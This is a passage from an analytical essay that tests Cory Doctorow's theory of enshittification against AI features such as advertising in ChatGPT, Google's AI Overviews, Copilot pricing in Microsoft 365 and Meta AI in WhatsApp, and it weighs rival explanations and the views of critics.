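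This doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on a typical conversation, because the loss includes spending on research and on training future models. The cost of answering a question is also falling fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year.

Suppose answering a free user's questions costs $13 a year, and a year later answers of the same quality cost $1. ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay, so $3 billion of advertising revenue comes to about $2.70 for each of them. That would cover the $1 cost, provided they didn't ask many more questions. But if OpenAI gave them a new model that needed 13 times as much computing, the cost would return to $13.

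The Council's forecast is therefore probably wrong about today's assistants, which will soon be much cheaper to run, but it is more plausible for the newest models. Free users may get a weaker model than subscribers, as they already do in Gemini, and still have a better assistant than anyone had a few years earlier.

More people are also willing to pay for ChatGPT than earlier estimates suggested. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of its users pay, but Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that it now has more than 100 million paying users, or about 8% of the total. Advertising brings in only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

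OpenAI is nevertheless under pressure to earn more. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, says annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, some 20% below the company's target. At the third quarter's rate, the adjusted loss would come to about $44 billion a year, and advertising revenue would have to grow about 15-fold to cover that by itself. This gives OpenAI a strong incentive to show more advertisements or to include them in ChatGPT's answers.

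Doctorow's claim that AI companies can't afford to wait is too strong, at least for OpenAI. The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, but a person familiar with its finances told Forlini it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, it could continue at this rate for almost three years. Its investors may be less patient, because the company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 and will want to show growth.

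### How easily people could switch

ChatGPT's users can leave more easily than Facebook's, since their friends don't have to use the same assistant. The main obstacle is the information the assistant has about them, and Italy's competition authority saw the same risk in Meta AI. Users can ask ChatGPT to write down what it has stored about them and paste the result into a rival, which takes a few minutes but leaves behind the details of old conversations. Connecting a new assistant to an email account and a calendar takes a little longer. Switching is easy for most people, but not for those attached to a particular chatbot. The Norwegian Consumer Council mentions users of the companion chatbot Replika who were devastated when they lost their AI partners, and a rival's chatbot would not have replaced those partners.

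Organisations find it harder than individuals to leave an assistant, as they do with office software. A company may have connected the assistant to its internal systems and built products on it. The Council warns that such a company could be stuck if the provider suddenly changed the service or raised the price, and it tells public bodies to be especially careful. But OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to its business customers, so the customers who would find it hardest to leave are more likely to face price rises than advertisements, as in Krugman's version of the theory. The advertisements go to people who can leave fairly easily.

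Developers already switch readily, because replacing one AI model with another can be a small change to a program. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 attracted 5.9% of developers' spending on models for their own software, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. Forlini says Google's new Neon model has been growing in popularity on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. Ordinary users probably switch more slowly, as many do with search engines.

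Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how far an assistant can decline. Their makers cannot add advertising to copies that people already have, and several companies can offer the same model and compete on price. Amazon released one, Ergo, in early December. However, most people won't run a model themselves, and a company that runs it for them has to pay for the computing. A free assistant without advertising therefore still needs a subsidy, which gets smaller as models get cheaper to run.

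## Where the pattern fits and where other explanations do better

People who see advertisements in ChatGPT can leave fairly easily, unlike people who see the AI button in WhatsApp. The eight cases differ just as much in what got worse and who gained, and the evidence is far better for some than for others.

| Case | Who was locked in | What got worse | Who gained | Could they refuse? | Evidence |
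|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI buttons in Google's apps | People and schools with years of files at Google | Clutter and accidental taps | Perhaps shareholders | With difficulty | Good on the designs, weak on the motive |
| AI Overviews: searchers | Few people | Answers are harder to check, but satisfaction didn't fall | Google, and some searchers | Only with an extension or another search engine | Strong for desktop computers |
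| AI Overviews: publishers | Nearly all publishers | About 40% fewer clicks when an overview appears | Google, and some searchers | Since June 2026, at a cost | Strong on clicks, weak on income |
| Copilot in Microsoft 365 | Households with files and habits in Office | Price, by 29% to 46% in Australia | Microsoft | Yes, if they found the Classic plan | Strong on price, undecided on deception |
| Copilot in Windows | Most Windows users | Clutter | Hardly anyone | Partly, while Firefox users could refuse completely | Moderate |
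| Meta AI in WhatsApp | People with contacts there, and some chatbot makers | Clutter, privacy and choice of assistant | Meta and advertisers | They could ignore the button but not remove it | Strong on the ban, weak on harm to users |
| AI posts in social feeds | Users with friends there, and creators | Creators' share of income, and perhaps quality | Makers of slop, and platforms | Partly, through filters | Weak on the amount and on any decline |
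| Advertising in ChatGPT | Few people, but more businesses | Advertisements beside the answers | OpenAI | Yes, with fewer messages or a dearer plan | Good on revenue, little on the answers |

None of the eight goes through all three of Doctorow's stages. The best-documented losses fell on publishers, who are not the people complaining about AI buttons, and on Microsoft's home subscribers, whose software has no advertisers to favour.

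Publishers can opt out of Google's AI features, but hardly any seem to have done so by 7 September 2026. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) describes what happened when Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search, opted out on 1 September. Within an hour, its appearances in those features had fallen by more than 99%, and its links vanished from AI overviews even on searches where it still ranked first. Both came back when it opted in again four weeks later. Of about 129,000 sites with a full record of 50 citations, all but 550 had appeared in an overview during the last two days of the data, 6 and 7 September. The sites that appeared included nearly all of the 9,599 that had used Google-Extended to keep their pages out of Google's other AI products.

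Publishers get few readers from Google's overviews, which weakens the argument that they stay because overviews are good for them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* followed 900 Americans for a month and found that they clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. Publishers may be afraid of losing their place in ordinary search, or they may have left the default setting alone. Some may not have had the switch yet. As with Facebook's users, we can't infer from their staying that they are content.

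### Five explanations and their predictions

An unwanted AI feature could have at least five causes, and each should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Extraction from locked-in users | The company earns more from each user, and treats people worst where leaving is hardest |
| A growth story for investors | The company advertises its user numbers, and loses interest in the feature when investors do |
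| A race between rivals | Competitors release similar features within months of each other, even at a loss |
| Passing on the cost of AI | Prices and limits follow the cost of running the feature, and ease when it falls |
| An immature product | The feature improves quickly, and the complaints fade even if leaving is no easier |

Microsoft's home plans fit the first explanation best, because the company charged more to people who had reasons to stay and did little to tell them about a cheaper plan. AI Overviews count against it. Agarwal and Sen found no rise in clicks on advertisements, and the study of 900 Americans found that people who saw an overview were more likely to end their browsing session. A company trying to make more money from advertising would want its users to keep searching. Lock-in also can't explain why AI features appeared nearly everywhere at once, because Firefox and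 the search engine Qwant, whose users can leave in minutes, added them too.

The growth-stock argument explains why Google and Meta publicise monthly user counts that include people who opened an assistant once. It explains Mozilla's AI features less well, because Mozilla has no share price to protect. Alphabet's shares also fell sharply in October despite Gemini's billion users. The argument would gain support if AI buttons disappeared soon after a stock market crash, regardless of what users thought of them by then.

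The timing supports the idea of a race between Microsoft and Google, which both built assistants into their office suites and raised prices in January 2025. Google also made its assistant much cheaper for businesses, as a company might if it feared losing them. But a race doesn't explain why Microsoft left the Classic plans out of its emails, since a company worried about losing customers to a competitor has good reason to tell them about a cheaper option.

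Costs plausibly explain why OpenAI started selling ads and why Google limited free accounts to its lightest model. They don't explain why Australians who turned Copilot off, and so cost Microsoft nothing in computing, still paid the full price increase. The cost explanation should also be easy to test. If AI keeps getting cheaper as fast as Epoch AI estimates, a price increase that only covered costs should soon shrink or pay for a much better assistant.

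There is good evidence for the last explanation in search, where Oumi found that overviews became more accurate within four months. Complaints about wrong answers may well fade. But a better product doesn't address objections to the price of Microsoft 365 or to advertisements in ChatGPT, and it makes things worse for publishers because better summaries give people less reason to click.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same feature. Google may have launched AI Overviews because it feared ChatGPT, and its power over publishers may explain why they had to wait two years for a proper way to opt out.

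### A word for any decline

Many people object more to how Doctorow's word is now used than to his theory. DCHP, a historical dictionary of Canadian English, now records a second sense that covers "any area of contemporary life", with a quotation about a supermarket chain. Making Science Public (2025), a blog on the language of science, quotes a description of the word's spread to video games and television. Carrigan (2024), in *The enshittification of enshittification*, complains that the concept was about how things get worse, but that in everyday speech people use it to say only that they have.

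Loose use is a serious problem for anyone who uses the word as an explanation. If it covers a wrong answer in an AI Overview, a cluttered menu in Windows and a 46% price rise, it can't explain why any of them happened or how to fix them. Doctorow replies that loose use brings more people to the theory, but that doesn't answer the complaint. A better reply is that many words have both a loose and a strict meaning. People say they are depressed when their team loses, and doctors can still diagnose depression. The strict meaning survives as long as people making serious claims say which meaning they intend.

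Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, tries to preserve the strict meaning of the term by listing what it excludes. In *The evasive evitability of enshittification* (2025), he says that charging money, leaving bugs unfixed and copying a competitor's features are not enshittification, though any of them may be a bad idea. He accepts telling users about a useful new feature but not pestering them about a feature to meet a quarterly target, and he says the feature in such cases is typically a misguided use of AI.

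One way to check whether "enshittification" adds anything to a complaint is to replace it with "got worse". If the complaint is that Notepad has too many buttons, the meaning stays the same. A complaint about Microsoft 365 would lose the claim that Microsoft could count on people to keep paying, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### Old economics under a new name

Other critics think the strict meaning is familiar too. flyingpenguin's *Cory Doctorow's Enshitification Campaign is Just Econ 101* describes "enshittification" as the 2010s name for monopoly, and traces the rest of the theory to Mancur Olson's 1965 analysis of collective action and George Stigler's 1971 account of how industries capture their regulators. According to Policy Options (2023), the economist Tim Harford says economists have long understood why platforms treat early customers well. Similar words were also in use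 by 2018. Current Affairs' *Why the Internet is Turning to Shit* mentions an article from that year on Facebook's "enshittening" and another on the "crapification" of Boeing's aircraft.

The objection that the theory of enshittification repeats standard economics is mostly right, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. If the parts are standard economics, then decades of research support the theory, and a critic can't consistently dismiss it as both well known and made up. Doctorow also adds the idea of twiddling, the constant adjustment of prices, search rankings and other terms through software, which few earlier monopolists could have managed.

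The older terms are often more useful for a particular case, though, because each comes with a test and a remedy. To assess "bundling", regulators can check whether people can buy the parts separately and at what discount. When Meta shut other chatbots out of WhatsApp, regulators could order it to restore access without deciding which of Doctorow's stages it had reached. Tim Wu, a law professor, makes a case against Amazon similar to Doctorow's using the term "extraction", according to Matt Lucky's review of their books for ProMarket.

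### Features that lose money

It seems odd to accuse a company of extracting anything with an AI feature that loses money. Doctorow has some sympathy with this objection. In The New World's *Cory Doctorow, the gatecrasher at the AI party*, he says AI differs from enshittification because companies skipped the stage of offering something obviously better or cheaper than what people had. He calls AI "a collection of moderately useful tools" promoted as something supernatural.

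His reason is hard to accept now that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. They have been getting a good, heavily subsidised product, as the first stage of enshittification predicts. That makes the objection stronger for chatbots, which may get worse later but have mostly been getting better.

This argument is weaker for AI added to established software, because the software itself was the good first stage. People became attached to Word and Gmail long before either had an assistant. A company can also lose money on a feature overall while still taking money from particular customers. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $50 a year more for an office suite with AI. Twenty of them use the AI heavily, which costs the company $300 each, and the other 80 never open it. The company takes in $5,000 and spends $6,000, so it loses $1,000. But the 80 have paid $4,000 for a feature they never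 used, and that money helped cover the cost of serving the heavy users.

Publishers are in a similar position, since losing a reader hurts them whether or not Google profits from the summary. So a loss on the company's accounts is good evidence that shareholders haven't gained yet, but it doesn't show that nobody has been harmed.

### Design or neglect

Two critics who agree with much of Doctorow's argument describe a less deliberate process than his stages can suggest. Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, argues that large platforms used to improve their products constantly because their managers feared losing to a competitor. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 on the theory that it spent too much on quality. Karpf predicted that the company would go bankrupt. It didn't, partly because fines and lawsuits arrived more slowly than he had expected,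 and he thinks other technology bosses concluded that they had been spending too much as well. On this account, products can get worse because companies stop trying to improve them, even if nobody plans to take value from users.

Karpf offers this as a partly formed idea, and Meta's experiment with showing some people less AI slop counts against it, because a company that had given up on optimisation wouldn't run such an experiment. The problem may be what Meta optimises for, since it left its most popular AI creators alone.

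Pennarun thinks companies make their products worse because they are frightened, and says he can't think of one that did it out of success. In his experience, the danger comes when founders lose control to people who don't understand why customers liked the product, or when nearly everyone who might want it already has it and growth slows. Companies can see both coming, so he thinks they can avoid decline. His advice includes watching for the slowdown years ahead and making it easy for customers to leave, so that the company has to stay good. He points to Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system and Git, a tool that makes it easy for anyone to start a rival version of Linux. Torvalds's version is still the main one.

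Fear explains AI Overviews well, given what people at Google told Seufert about chatbots. But Pennarun wrote his essay to reassure customers after his company had raised money from investors, so he had an interest in concluding that decline is a choice. He also claims that Google does worse when search gets worse, but the evidence in the antitrust case makes that doubtful.

Doctorow's best answer is that his theory doesn't depend on anyone's character. In his 2024 Locus essay, he says technology bosses always tried to shift value towards investors, and that the four checks used to stop them. Neglect fits this account as easily as greed does, because lock-in also protects careless companies. In *What to do when your internet is beginning to smell*, Brooker (2025) quotes Doctorow calling such companies "too big to care".

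The answer works, but if greed, fear and laziness all count as enshittification, critics can't use the word as proof that a company meant to harm anyone. They can still look for signs of intent in the company's mistakes. A careless company should sometimes make mistakes that hurt itself, such as charging too little or making a feature too easy to turn off. If nearly all the mistakes favour the company, carelessness is a less plausible explanation.

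### Critics of profit and defenders of markets

Critics on the left say Doctorow's remedies don't go far enough. Current Affairs points out that he traces decline to companies wanting to charge as much and spend as little as possible, then proposes remedies that leave profit-seeking companies in charge. It calls these remedies "palliatives" and wants publicly owned alternatives, including a search engine. It also notes that Google's founders once warned that advertising gives search engines mixed incentives, and that they wanted a transparent competitor run by academics.

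Kevin Crane, reviewing the book for the socialist website Counterfire, adds that monopoly is a normal product of capitalism and that "rent" is a loose metaphor for what technology companies collect. He doubts that breaking up these companies would be enough, because competitors can also treat customers badly. Doctorow himself says that Apple and Google have spent years making their document formats incompatible to spite each other's users. Belleflamme also thinks that competition can lower quality, though he does not oppose markets.

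Firefox is a rough test of the argument about profit. Its non-profit owner, Mozilla, added AI and hopes to earn money from it, but also gave users a way to turn it off completely. Non-profit ownership may have had more effect on how Mozilla treated people who objected than on what it built. Crane's example of Wikipedia supports his argument better, because Wikipedia sells no advertising and has held up well against AI slop.

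Defenders of markets make the opposite complaint. The technology blogger Rickard, in *Are Things Getting Worse?*, suspects that early users are nostalgic and points out that the big platforms have more users than ever, much as Thelot does. He says that a company that takes too much creates an opening for competitors, and that this cycle may be speeding up. In Pluralistic's *The 40-year economic mistake that let Google conquer (and enshittify) the world*, Doctorow blames decades of weak antitrust enforcement on a stronger version of this argument, which holds that new companies appear the instant a monopoly abuses its customers.

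ChatGPT's success supports Rickard's argument. The chatbot became a serious threat to Google within a few years, even though Google dominated search and paid other companies to make its search engine their default. But the new competition hasn't helped everyone. Publishers lost readers because of Google's response to ChatGPT. Meta banned competitors' chatbots from WhatsApp when they became popular there, and regulators had to make it let them back in.

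### When most people are worse off

A feature can annoy most of the people who have it and still do more good than harm. Suppose that out of 100 users, 30 gain 10 units of benefit each from a new AI feature and 70 lose 3 each because it gets in their way. The gains come to 300 and the losses to 210, for a net gain of 90. Yet comments on the announcement would be very negative, and in a poll, 70% would oppose the feature.

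Demand might explain AI posts in social feeds better than enshittification does. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede et al., 2026) argues that slop meets a real demand, because people collectively want more content than humans can supply, and that some slop has an aesthetic value of its own. If that is right, the number of complaints is a poor measure of whether feeds have got worse.

The total doesn't settle the matter, because the company could have done better. The table shows what happens if it adds a switch that takes effort worth 1 to find and use.

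| How the company supplies the feature | 30 who like it | 70 who don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | +300 | −210 | +90 |
| On, with an off switch | +300 | −70 | +230 |
| Off, with an on switch | +270 | 0 | +270 |

Either switch is better than none, but the off switch has to be easy to find. If using it takes effort worth 4, nobody will bother to avoid a loss of 3, and the total goes back to 90. A setting buried four menus deep may therefore be no better than no setting.

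Leaving the feature off at first gives the best result in the table, as long as the people who would like it know it exists. If only 8 of the 30 find it, the total is 72, which is lower than if everyone had been unable to turn it off. Companies can therefore have an honest reason to turn a feature on for everyone. As Allcott and colleagues found with Bing, some people discover they like a product only after trying it. A company could show people the feature once, ask whether they want it, and accept the answer.

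The total also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. If each person who has the feature costs outside websites 1 in lost income, as AI Overviews might, the total with the feature always on falls from 90 to −10. With the off switch, only 30 people keep it, and the total is 200. If the company instead charges all 100 users 4 more, the total stays at 90 because the company gains the 400 that users lose, but users as a group are 310 worse off overall.

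These numbers are invented, and researchers can't easily measure gains and losses in the same units. Even so, users could ask a company that claims they benefit overall to publish how many people keep a feature when clearly offered the option to turn it off.

### What would count against the framing

If enshittification is to explain anything, some findings must count against it. A defender of the strict version should already have given it up for Microsoft 365's home plans, which have no business customers. The broader claim, that a company is using lock-in to impose a worse deal, needs different tests for different features:

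- **Google's AI buttons:** internal records show that Google didn't count accidental taps or reward anyone for them, and most people keep the buttons when they can remove them in one step.
- **AI Overviews:** most searchers turn them on when they are off by default, advertising revenue per search doesn't rise because of them, and publishers that opt out keep their place in ordinary results.
- **Copilot in Microsoft 365:** most subscribers who see both plans and both prices on the same page choose the one with Copilot.
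- **Meta AI in WhatsApp:** people use it about as much when competing assistants are equally easy to reach and pay only what it costs to carry their messages.
- **AI posts in feeds:** people who haven't been told which year each feed comes from like recent ones as much as older ones, and those who get a filter for AI posts soon turn it off.
- **Advertising in ChatGPT:** answers are the same in accounts with and without advertising, and the number of advertisements stays low after growth slows.

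Someone who defends the enshittification explanation can always say that the decline hasn't started yet. That is a fair reply for ChatGPT, whose advertising is only ten months old, but it turns the explanation into a forecast. Anyone who expects paid recommendations in ChatGPT's answers should give a date by which they expect them, and say what they will conclude if OpenAI has kept its promise until then.
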